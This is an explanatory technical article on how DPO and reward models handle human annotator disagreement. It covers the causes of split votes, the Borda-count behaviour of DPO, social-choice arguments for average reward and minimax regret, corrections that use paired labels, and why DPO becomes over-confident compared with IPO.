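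Other research suggests that slips are common. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If people change their answer to a repeated two-way question 25% of the time, and their slips are independent, each answer has about a 15% chance of differing from their settled view (2 × 0.146 × 0.854 = 0.25). Slips alone would then split the votes of four annotators who all prefer the same response 47% of the time, more than the 39% of MultiPref pairs that diverge.

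This calculation probably overstates the role of mistakes. The 25% comes from other tasks, and people may change their answer because the choice is close, which is ambiguity rather than error. The 39% also leaves out splits in which every preference was slight. The calculation still shows that a high rate of disagreement does not by itself prove that people have different tastes.

The researchers' imperfect agreement with one another is another reason for caution. Three of them independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. When two labellers counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes, Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively.

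This is moderate agreement, well above chance. It supports the general finding that style and interpretation account for many splits, but the frequencies are approximate. With samples of 100 pairs or fewer, a figure of 38% also has a sampling error of about plus or minus ten percentage points or more. The difference between 38% and 44% for verbosity could therefore easily be chance, but the difference between 20% and 0% for disputes over two refusals is probably real.

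### How reward models score divided pairs

A reward model could in principle learn to predict a narrow margin where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained one version on the majority vote and another on every individual vote as a separate example. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to a judge picking the response that the model scored higher. A value of 0.5 would mean no preference.

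| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority vote | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority vote | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

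On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes was slightly more confident on diverging pairs than on pairs where annotators agreed. It was most confident where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. The model trained on every vote was less confident overall, but its confidence was still almost the same on agreed and diverging pairs.

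A probability of about 0.8 is reasonable for a single divided pair, since a 3–1 vote suggests 0.75. But unanimous pairs receive about the same value, so a developer cannot use the score to tell divided pairs from unanimous ones. The models did give lower values to ties. Responses that people consider equal are often similar, whereas the two necklace answers are easy to tell apart, and a reward model can learn that people usually prefer longer answers.

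Zhang and colleagues then used small reward gaps to identify diverging pairs. They measured how well this worked with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that the gap is smaller for a random diverging pair than for a random pair that annotators agreed on. The majority-vote models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and models trained on every vote scored 0.438 and 0.489, all slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Models that predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single number did better.

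Regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 scores directly, had the same weakness. One trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores predicted an average gap between responses of 0.81 points on pairs where annotators agreed and 0.83 on pairs where they had significant preferences for opposite responses. Zhang and colleagues did not test DPO, but DPO fits its implicit rewards with the Bradley-Terry loss, so there is reason to expect similar behaviour.

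AI judges, which now supply many of the labels for DPO, are no more likely to reflect this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues gave one the MultiPref pairs in which annotators disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The judge preferred the complying response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, and declared a tie in most of the rest. On underspecified prompts, responses that covered several interpretations received an average score of 8.48 out of 10 from a judge, while those that asked the user for clarification averaged 6.94, though both are defensible ways to handle an unclear request. A dataset labelled this way would contain consistent preferences on questions on which people disagree.

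### Preferences that change with context

If missing context causes a disagreement, stating the context should resolve it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) introduces a dataset to test whether reward models can use such context. The paper starts from the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between basic value judgements, which are meant to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and nonbasic ones. Most preference labels are nonbasic. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor.

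In one example, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza industry. A student working on a nutrition project should prefer the first, and a student preparing for a business competition should prefer the second. Every pair in the dataset comes with two contexts that reverse the preference in this way, so no model can do better than chance on average without a context.

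Some contexts are one-sentence criteria and others describe a situation. The researchers measured how often each model picked the response that the dataset marks as better. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50% without context, 90% with a criterion and 75% with a situation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 87% with a criterion and 75% with a situation. After the researchers fine-tuned it on their training data, it scored 98.5% and 96%, respectively.

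These results show that some apparent ambiguity comes only from an incomplete prompt, but the test is artificial. The researchers generated the dataset with GPT-4 Turbo and designed it so that context would settle every case. People who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time, a level that real preference data rarely approach.

Results on real preferences were weaker. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 human judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot responses, and had GPT-4 guess a plausible context for each prompt. Adding the guess raised the accuracy of the nine models they tested by about 1 to 8 percentage points. The gains were much larger when GPT-4 could see which response the person had chosen, but the context it wrote may then have given away the answer. GPT-4 may often have guessed wrong when it could not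 see the choice, so the small gain in that case does not show that context matters little.

The researchers separate these two problems mathematically. Let Δ be the true reward gap between two responses in the user's actual context c, and let Δ̂ be the model's estimate of that gap. If the model guesses the context to be ĉ, then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the model's error when it knows the context, and the second is the error from guessing the wrong context. Suppose the long necklace answer has a reward advantage of 2 for an undecided buyer and −2 for someone who asked in passing. A model that has learned both values perfectly but mistakes one user for the other is off by 4, and all of that error comes from the second term. Asking the user a question might correct the mistake, but collecting more labels without context would not.

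Models also have to use the context they receive. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction that the response should be nonsense and its rating random, which should have reduced agreement with the original preferences to 50%. On one benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter reward model still matched those preferences 81% of the time before the additional fine-tuning and 54% afterwards. GPT-4 Turbo matched them 49% of the time.

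Context can include a description of the user, so opposed tastes can be treated as a form of missing context. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles with GPT-4's help and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test pairs as each user would. The fine-tuned reward model matched 53% of these labels on average without a profile, 80% with the true profile, and 76% with a profile that GPT-4 had inferred from 32 of the user's earlier choices. Real people may be less consistent than these simulated users, but a record of who made each choice could still explain some disagreements that look irreducible when the votes are pooled.

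## What DPO learns when people disagree

DPO fits one implicit reward to all annotators' labels. If annotators have different rewards, the fitted reward has to be a compromise, and the loss function determines which one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes the more general point that a machine learning loss that combines many people's data acts as a voting rule, whether or not its designers intended one.

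### One reward for two kinds of reader

Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Half have a reward gap of 3 in favour of the long necklace answer, and the other half have a gap of 1 in favour of the short one. The average gap is 1 in favour of the long answer, and a gap of 1 gives a σ(1) = 73% chance of choosing it. But the first half picks it 95% of the time and the second half 27% of the time, so the long answer wins only 61% of the pooled judgements. The two figures differ because the sigmoid is nonlinear. DPO fits the 61% with an implicit margin of 0.45, less than half the true average gap.

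Strength is lost because the sigmoid flattens as the gap grows. A gap of 2 yields 88% of the votes and a gap of 3 yields 95%, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. According to *The Sign Estimator*, the standard approach gives too much influence to weak or uncertain preferences and too little to strong ones.

A single Bradley-Terry model can still match the pooled share when there are only two responses, but generally can't match all the shares when there are three. Bradley-Terry requires the log-odds of response 3 beating response 1 to equal the log-odds of 2 beating 1 plus the log-odds of 3 beating 2. Shirali and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common types of user, whose rewards for the three responses are 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. In the mixture, the log-odds are 1.00 for 2 beating 1 and 1.42 for 3 beating 2, which add up to 2.42, but the log-odds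 of 3 beating 1 are 2.40. No three rewards reproduce all the shares exactly, though the discrepancy is tiny and both types rank the responses in the same order. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) turns this condition into a measure, computed from the log-odds around triangles of responses, that is zero exactly when the preferences fit Bradley-Terry.

### Borda count

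Even when no reward fits all the shares, DPO ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss rank responses this way, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO.

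The proof assumes unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to give each response any probability. Write r̂(y) for the implicit reward of response y. Under the DPO gradient, each win for y pushes r̂(y) up and each loss pushes it down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite result. Training comes to rest when these pushes cancel, which happens when

average over y′ of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

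The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side rises with r̂(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward.

This result covers the order of the implicit rewards but not the size of the gaps between them. Implicit rewards are also relative to the reference policy, so a response that had a high probability under the reference policy can remain the most probable without having the highest Borda count.

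If all annotators share one reward, the Borda ranking is the same as the reward ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that it matches the ranking by average reward when people's deviations from the average are independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution for every response. Near-ties and careless mistakes therefore need not distort DPO's ranking. However, opposed tastes and missing context can distort it, because people may agree about one response and be deeply divided about another.

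Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of reward when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises the average reward by 1.2, but 80% of users prefer answers that omit it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

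Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda count can rank responses differently from average reward even when most of the feedback on every pair favours the response with the higher average. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Someone who likes long summaries best and medium ones second might vote for a short summary over a medium one to lower the Borda count of medium summaries, the main rival to long ones.

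### The medium-length summary

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which DPO favours a response that no type of user strongly prefers. In it, three equally common types of user have the following rewards for summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Type A (likes long) | Type B (likes short) | Type C (likes medium slightly) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
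| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Against the short summary, the medium one wins 73% of type A's votes, 5% of type B's and 73% of type C's, which averages 50.3%. By symmetry, it also wins 50.3% against the long summary, while the short and long summaries tie. The medium summary therefore has the highest Borda count, even though it has the lowest average reward. If type B preferred the short summary even more strongly, the 50.3% average would barely change, because type B already gives the short summary 95% of its votes.

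DPO favors the medium summary only slightly, since a share of 50.3% corresponds to an implicit margin of 0.013. If the reference policy gives each length a probability of one third and β is 0.1, the DPO model produces the medium summary 36% of the time and each of the others 32%. The best policy for the average reward would produce the medium summary 2% of the time and each of the others 49%. The main problem is that the DPO model has not learned to avoid medium summaries.

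The pooled votes in this example fit Bradley-Terry perfectly because the log-odds around the triangle add up to zero. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the annotators agree.

### A ranking that depends on the alternatives

A response's Borda count also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of people rate three responses.

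| Response | Type A | Type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Response 2 has the highest average reward and narrowly beats response 1 in direct comparison, 50.2% to 49.8%. But response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does, in 57% of judgements rather than 52%, so it gains more from comparisons with response 3.

Suppose the researchers sample responses 1 and 2 equally often. If response 3 makes up 2% of the samples, the Borda counts of responses 1 and 2 are 0.5005 and 0.5014, so response 2 ranks higher. If response 3 makes up 4%, the counts are 0.5020 and 0.5018, so response 1 ranks higher. The order changes at about 3.7%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more labels does not help, because DPO approaches these values with unlimited data.

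The reversal is between two nearly tied responses, but the gap can grow. When all three responses are sampled equally often, response 1 leads response 2 by 0.524 to 0.507. If the annotators then become noisier, so that each reward gap affects their choices half as much, response 2 leads again. Neither change affects the average rewards.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in Pew Research Center surveys. They treated political groups as types and inferred each group's rewards from how often its members chose each answer. Changing how often the alternatives appear could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one answer to another could change the ranking.

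In one survey question, 5,101 people rated how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, Borda count ranked the third of the four answers first, although each political group ranked it second or third. The average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. The data are survey answers rather than chatbot responses, and the method assumes that everyone in a political group has the same rewards. The surveys therefore make such reversals plausible when real people disagree, but they do not measure how often reversals occur in DPO training.

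### The argument for average reward

These examples count against DPO only if average reward is the right standard. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is, on the premise that one policy has to serve everybody. Developers often cannot tell which type of user is asking, and they may want to give everyone the same answer on questions of truth or safety.

Shirali and colleagues also assume that each type has its own reward function and that the overall score of a response should depend only on the rewards the types give to that response. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between types. For example, we cannot tell from the labels whether type A's rewards for the three summaries are 0, 1 and 4 or 10, 11 and 14. They therefore require a scoring rule that ranks the responses in the same order whatever the constants are.

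If the types' rewards can vary freely over some range and the rule is continuous or monotonic, only a weighted sum of the rewards, or an increasing function of that sum such as its cube, satisfies this requirement. Both give the same ranking. The remaining step is to give each person equal weight, on the grounds that unequal weights need a strong justification.

The argument also holds only if a unit of reward means the same thing for every annotator. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap is the log-odds of a choice. An annotator who picks the long answer 95% of the time has a gap of 2.9, and one who picks the short answer 73% of the time has a gap of 1.0. The second annotator may care less about the choice, or may care just as much but read less carefully. In either case, averaging the rewards gives the first annotator nearly three times as much influence.

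### Objections from fairness

The maximin rule chooses the response that is best for whoever fares worst. In the summary example, it selects the medium summary, which gives everyone a reward of 1, while each of the others gives somebody 0. By this standard, the result that Shirali and colleagues call the promotion of mediocrity is the fair one.

Their argument rules out maximin because of the unknown constants. Adding 10 to all of type A's and type C's rewards means type B always fares worst, so maximin switches to the short summary even though every vote stays the same. Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's rewards, fails for the same reason. A defender of maximin can reply that this is a reason to collect better data. Absolute ratings, such as the five-point helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, might supply the missing zero point, but only if people use the scale in the same way.

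In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025, first posted in 2024), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis look for a single policy that minimises the largest regret among the groups. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with the policy that would be best for that group alone. Adding a constant to a group's rewards does not change its regret, so the objection to maximin does not apply.

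If the KL penalty is negligible, always writing the medium summary gives types A and B a regret of 3 units each. Writing a short summary half the time and a long one the other half gives them a regret of 2 units each and type C a regret of 1 unit. Minimising the largest regret therefore avoids the medium summary, as maximising average reward does, but for a different reason.

The argument for averaging does not apply to regret, because regret scores a response partly by the rewards of other responses. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the same is true of Borda count. The theorem about weighted sums therefore does not exclude Borda count, and their case against it depends on examples such as the sampling reversal.

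People also disagree about how much intense preferences should count. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of users slightly prefer response 2 (a reward of 1, against 0.5 for response 1), and the other 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). Response 2 wins 56% of the votes, but its average reward is −0.1, against 0.5 for response 1. Choosing by average reward protects the minority here, but it would also let a small group with extreme views overrule everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous.

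In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang treat satisfying users on average as a minimal requirement for serving a diverse population, and note that it is unclear whether RLHF or DPO meets even that. Shirali and colleagues concede that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight. Their theorem narrows the options for anyone who has only comparisons, but it cannot show that averaging is fair.

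### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

Even if average reward is accepted as the target, it cannot be estimated from anonymous comparisons, in which nobody records which labels came from the same person. Suppose everyone in a population has a reward gap of 0.24 in favour of response 2. Response 2 then wins 56% of the votes, the same share as when 10% of users find it offensive. The average reward favours response 2 in the first population and response 1 in the second, but collecting more anonymous labels would not distinguish the two.

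Shirali and colleagues prove that this holds for any continuous model of how people choose. One of their proofs replaces 99% of a population with people who are completely indifferent and multiplies the rewards of the remaining 1% by 100. The ranking of responses by average reward stays the same, but the votes are now within half a percentage point of an even split. A larger indifferent share and a larger multiplier can bring the votes arbitrarily close to an even split, so no fixed number of labels can guarantee finding the right ranking more often than guessing would.

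Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, calculate exactly how much anonymous votes leave undetermined. They code a vote for one response as +1 and for the other as −1, and define m as the average vote an annotator would give if they judged the same pair many times. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of m across annotators. It ranges from 0, when all annotators have the same m even if their individual votes vary, to 1, when half always vote for one response and half always vote for the other. They also define α as the share of judgements in which the annotator would have declared a tie or abstained if allowed to.

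A vote of 70% to 30% is compatible with any value of τ from 0 to 0.84, and with up to 60% of the judgements being hidden ties. Allowing annotators to abstain reveals α. Asking the same annotators again reveals τ through a simple formula:

τ = 2 × (disagreement rate between different annotators − disagreement rate of annotators with themselves)

If two annotators disagree about the necklace answers 50% of the time, and one annotator asked twice changes their choice 20% of the time, τ is 0.6. Most of the disagreement is persistent, and more votes will not remove it. The formula holds only if an annotator's two choices are independent apart from their taste. If annotators remember their first choice and repeat it, the disagreement will look more persistent than it is.

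Saravanan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated data, where a program had to choose whether to treat each disagreement as noise, personalise the response or ask for more information. It did little better than chance with anonymous votes alone, but reliably chose correctly when it also had repeats and abstentions. However, the simulation used 512 anonymous votes per comparison and MultiPref has four, so with real data a model would have to pool evidence across many prompts.

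### Two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can be improved if the labels come in pairs from the same annotator. The two labels can concern different prompts, and nobody needs to know anything else about the annotator. The improvement relies on a better approximation to the average of the sigmoids. If Δ is a person's reward gap, Δ̄ its average over people and V its variance, then

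average of σ(Δ) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) V

Standard DPO keeps only σ(Δ̄). The additional term uses the second derivative σ″, which is negative when Δ̄ is positive, so disagreement pulls the predicted vote toward 50%. The first-order corrected version of DPO replaces Δ̄ with the implicit margin ρ and multiplies the additional term by a strength α (not the α used above for the share of ties). Theory suggests α = 1, and α = 0 gives standard DPO.

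Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises a sum of losses over individual labels can recover V from anonymous labels, because any such sum depends on the population only through the overall share of votes. Most practical methods minimise a sum of this kind.

Paired labels provide the information needed to estimate V. The researchers train an additional model to predict the probability that one person makes both of two given choices. Applying this model to the same comparison twice gives the average of σ(Δ)², from which they calculate the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing that variance by σ′(Δ̄)² gives an estimate of V.

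For the two kinds of necklace reader, with gaps of 3 and −1, the method estimates V at 3.0, although the true value is 4. The correction changes the predicted share for the long answer from 73% to 59%, much closer to the actual 61%. This approximation gets less accurate as people differ more.

Shirali and colleagues tried the correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three types of user whose favourite responses lay at evenly spaced positions. Ordinary DPO favoured the middle position, while the best policy for the average reward favoured the two outer ones. With a correction strength of 1, DPO also favoured the outer positions, and greater strengths brought it closer to the best policy.

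### Learning only from unanimous votes

A loss that finds the best policy for the average reward exactly, given enough data, needs much richer labels. Shirali and colleagues assume that there are n equally common types and that one member of each type judges every pair. Their loss ignores every pair on which the types disagree. On the rest, it is the ordinary DPO loss with the margin multiplied by n:

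L = −ln σ(nρ)

This works because the share of unanimous votes that favor each answer depends only on the sum of everyone's reward gaps. In the necklace example, both types choose the long answer with probability 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256, and both choose the short one with probability 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035. When they agree, they choose the long answer 88% of the time, which is σ(2), where 2 is the sum of the gaps, 3 and −1. Dividing that sum by the number of types gives the correct average of 1.

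Discarding split votes wastes 71% of the pairs in this example. With ten types who each favour the same response 60% of the time, all ten agree in only 0.6% of cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy must discard every split vote to find the best policy. Their proof considers populations in which most types have firm views and one or two waver. In these populations, the updates from split votes would have to satisfy contradictory conditions unless they were all zero.

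The theorem does not justify simply deleting contested pairs from an ordinary dataset. HelpSteer2's usual version leaves out pairs with high disagreement, but it does not use one annotator from each type, and the standard DPO loss does not multiply the margin by the number of types.

In a test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO ranked the two responses in the same order as the average reward in 67.4% of test cases, and the loss for unanimous votes raised this to 71.7%. For reward models, the figure rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, so training a reward model instead of using DPO made a much larger difference than the new loss did. The researchers drew new simulated votes for each pair until all three types agreed, so they lost no pairs, but this would be expensive with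 real annotators.

Shirali and colleagues suggest an indirect method that can use all the labels. It trains a reward model for each type of annotator, averages the models' scores, relabels the dataset using those averages and then runs ordinary DPO. This requires a separate model for each type and a way to identify each annotator's type.

### Choices among three responses and policies for groups

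Chidambaram and colleagues try to discover the groups from the data. They first show that one two-way comparison per person is not enough to recover how tastes are distributed in the population, even if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features such as relevance or style. If half the people have one set of weights and the other half the opposite weights, every comparison splits evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

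Asking each person to pick a favourite from three responses can distinguish divided readers from indifferent ones. Suppose half of the readers give a long answer a reward of 2, a medium one 0 and a short one −2, and the other half have the opposite rewards. Every two-way vote would split 50–50, as it would if all readers were indifferent. In a three-way choice, the long and short answers would each receive 44% of the votes and the medium one 12%, whereas indifferent readers would give each answer a third. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from econometrics that one such choice per person is enough to recover the distribution of tastes, given unlimited people and sufficiently varied responses.

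The proof that two-way comparisons fail applies only when each person makes one comparison. Two comparisons from the same person would be enough to reveal the opposing groups in this example, since each reader's answers would follow a pattern. Three-way choices are most useful when labels can't be linked to annotators.

The training method, EM-DPO, does need to know which labels came from the same annotator, but not which group the annotator belongs to. It trains several policies, one for each presumed group, and alternates between two steps:

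1. For each annotator, the algorithm estimates the probability of belonging to each group. It multiplies the group's current share of the population by the probabilities that the group's policy assigns to the annotator's choices, and rescales the results to add up to 1.
2. It retrains each policy on everyone's labels, weighted by these probabilities, and updates the group shares.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size and an annotator has made three choices. If the first group's policy gives each choice a probability of 0.8 and the second group's policy gives each 0.4, the products are 0.512 and 0.064. The annotator then belongs to the first group with probability 0.89, so their labels mostly train that group's policy. An annotator with only one label would be much harder to assign to a group.

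Developers have to choose the number of groups. Shirali and colleagues object that the procedure is complex, lacks guarantees, and needs additional assumptions to identify the groups. If the procedure succeeds, a user whose group is known can receive that group's policy instead of a compromise between long and short answers.

For users whose group is unknown, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one that minimises the largest regret of any group. A version that needs less compute repeatedly trains a single policy on the weighted labels, measures each group's regret and increases the weight of the groups with the highest regret. The resulting policy still has to compromise between groups, but it does so by a rule the developers chose explicitly.

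## Why DPO becomes over-confident

Ambiguity alone does not make DPO over-confident. Suppose a large number of annotators judge the two necklace answers and 60% choose the long one. If ρ is the implicit margin in favour of the long answer, the average DPO loss on this pair is

−0.6 ln σ(ρ) − 0.4 ln σ(−ρ)

which is lowest at ρ = logit(0.6) = 0.405. A larger margin would reduce the loss on the majority's labels but increase it by more on the minority's, so training settles on a mild preference that matches the votes.

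If only one annotator judged the pair and chose the long answer, the second term disappears. The remaining loss, −ln σ(ρ), has no minimum because it keeps falling as the margin ρ grows. It is 0.511 at a margin of 0.405, 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. DPO becomes over-confident because it treats one vote as if everybody would vote the same way.

### The unlimited margin

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that collecting a few labels per pair does not solve the problem. If 80% of people prefer one response, three randomly chosen people will all agree 52% of the time. When they do, the observed share is 100%, and the best policy for that share never produces the losing response.

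The KL penalty was meant to prevent such extremes, but here raising β can only slow the margin's growth. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for any β above zero, the margin goes to infinity in every policy that minimises the DPO loss. The proof assumes that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each response.

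The margin grows slowly in any case. If gradient descent could adjust the margin ρ directly, the weight σ(−ρ) would shrink roughly as e^(−ρ), and ρ would grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training ten times as long would add only about 2.3 to the margin. Developers usually stop long before the margin becomes enormous, but the stopping point then determines the model's confidence, regardless of how many people would agree with the label. That point is also difficult to choose. Barla and colleagues warn that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide because it is only loosely related to the quality of the model's responses.

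Real models share their parameters across all pairs, which offers some protection against over-confidence. If a dataset contains thousands of single-label pairs of long and short answers, and the long one wins 60% of them, a model that could only detect length would learn a margin of 0.405, because the pairs would act as repeated labels for one another. But a model with billions of parameters can also learn the peculiarities of each pair, and then nothing limits the individual margins. Fisch and colleagues consider their idealised case fairly realistic because datasets usually have one or a few labels per pair and far fewer pairs than the model has parameters.

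RLHF trains its reward model with the same logistic loss, so in theory it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is milder in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits and gives finite rewards. The KL penalty can balance a finite reward. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

### Identity Preference Optimization

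Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the unlimited margin to the logit. They describe a family of objectives, ΨPO, in which a policy maximises

average of Ψ(p) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to an alternative and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the logit for Ψ gives the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. The logit rises by 0.405 when p goes from 0.5 to 0.6, and by the same amount when p goes from 0.99 to about 0.993. Near certainty, the objective offers a large reward for a trivial gain in preference, and at p = 1 the reward is infinite.

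Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1. Let h be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that ρ = βh. The IPO loss for a pair is

(h − 1/(2β))²

This loss is zero at h = 1/(2β) and rises if h goes higher. When a share p of many labels favours one response, the average loss is lowest at h = (p − ½)/β. The table compares the two methods at β = 0.1, for a pair considered on its own. The multiplier is e^h, the factor by which training changes the odds of the winning response against the losing one.

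| Labels for the pair | DPO, log-ratio gap | DPO, multiplier | IPO, log-ratio gap | IPO, multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of many | 4.05 | 58 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 80% of many | 13.9 | about 1 million | 3 | 20 |
| One label | No limit | No limit | 5 | 148 |

IPO is still over-confident about a single label. If 60% of people would favour the response, the right gap by IPO's own standard is 1 at β = 0.1, but one label produces a gap of 5. The error is bounded, though, and β controls its size. With two responses that start at 50% each and a single label, IPO gives the winner a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO moves toward 100% at all three settings.

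IPO limits over-confidence, but it uses the same target gap for every single-label pair and does not identify which labels are doubtful. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this target corresponds to an implicit margin of ½, which is too high for close calls and too low for clear ones. Under Bradley-Terry, a margin of ½ means that 62% of judgements favour the winner. A pair that would split 52–48 should have a margin of 0.08 and a pair that would split 95–5 should have a margin of 2.94, but IPO pushes both toward 0.5.

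When annotators disagree, IPO learns the same ranking of responses as DPO and changes only the size of the gaps between them. With more than two responses and unlimited data, the IPO solution for h is the difference between the two responses' average win rates against the alternatives, divided by β. Those win rates are the responses' Borda counts, which also determine DPO's ranking.

The original evidence for IPO comes from toy problems. In one, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO policies on three possible responses with one label per pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 steps, the DPO policy produced A almost exclusively at every β they tried, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when β was high. This confirms the algebra but does not test whether IPO produces better language models. Label smoothing, which mixes a small share of the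 opposite label into the DPO loss, also makes the optimal margin finite.

### Which pairs get the strongest updates

DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, so the claim by Houliston and colleagues that it updates most strongly on mislabelled and ambiguous pairs is false at that stage. The weight never exceeds 1, so no pair can get more than twice its initial weight.

The plot that accompanies their argument exaggerates the effect. It shows the loss against A, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one relative to the reference policy, and the curve becomes infinitely steep as A approaches zero. Most of this steepness comes from the exponential in A = e^(ρ/β). When the loss is plotted against ρ instead, the magnitude of its slope never exceeds 1.

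The claim about mislabelled pairs, such as the earlier example in which an annotator clicked the wrong button, becomes true in a relative sense later in training. But DPO cannot distinguish such a pair from a correctly labelled one that the model has got wrong, and the correctly labelled pair needs the large update.

If a share p of judgements favours one response and the model has learned the matching margin, the update from a random label has an average weight of 2p(1 − p). That is 0.50 for an even split, 0.48 for a 60–40 split and 0.18 for a 90–10 split. So Houliston and colleagues are right that a well-fitted model keeps making larger updates on close calls than on clear ones. Over many labels, however, these updates cancel. In the 60–40 case, 60% of labels push the margin up with a weight of 0.4 and 40% push it down with a weight of 0.6, so each side contributes 0.24. The stronger updates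 from the minority labels keep the margin at 0.405, and a method that weakened only those updates would make the model more confident.

When each pair has only one label, no dissenting label on the same pair can offset the update. If the model overfits that label, the margin grows and the weight falls toward zero, so the pair's updates weaken. Houliston and colleagues suggest instead that an overfitted model is likely to rank ambiguous pairs worse than the reference policy does, which would give those pairs large weights. That could happen if the model had learned a spurious pattern from other pairs, but they neither derive nor measure the effect. The more general danger is that a doubtful label starts with the same weight as a reliable one, and training continues until the model has fitted both.

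### Low probabilities and the size of the gradient

Houliston and colleagues also argue that updates grow when a response is already improbable, because the gradient of its log-probability is ∇π/π and π is tiny. However, ∇π is itself proportional to π, so the factors of π largely cancel.

A language model computes the probability of each token from a list of scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and rescales the results to add up to 1. If z_j is the logit of token j, the derivative of the log-probability of token i is

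∂ ln π_i / ∂z_j = 1 − π_i if j = i, and −π_j otherwise

These derivatives all lie between −1 and 1. The derivative with respect to the token's own logit is 0.5 when the token's probability is 0.5, 0.999 when it is 0.001, and almost exactly 1 when it is one in a billion. An improbable token gets a larger gradient than a near-certain one, but the gradient barely grows once the probability is small.

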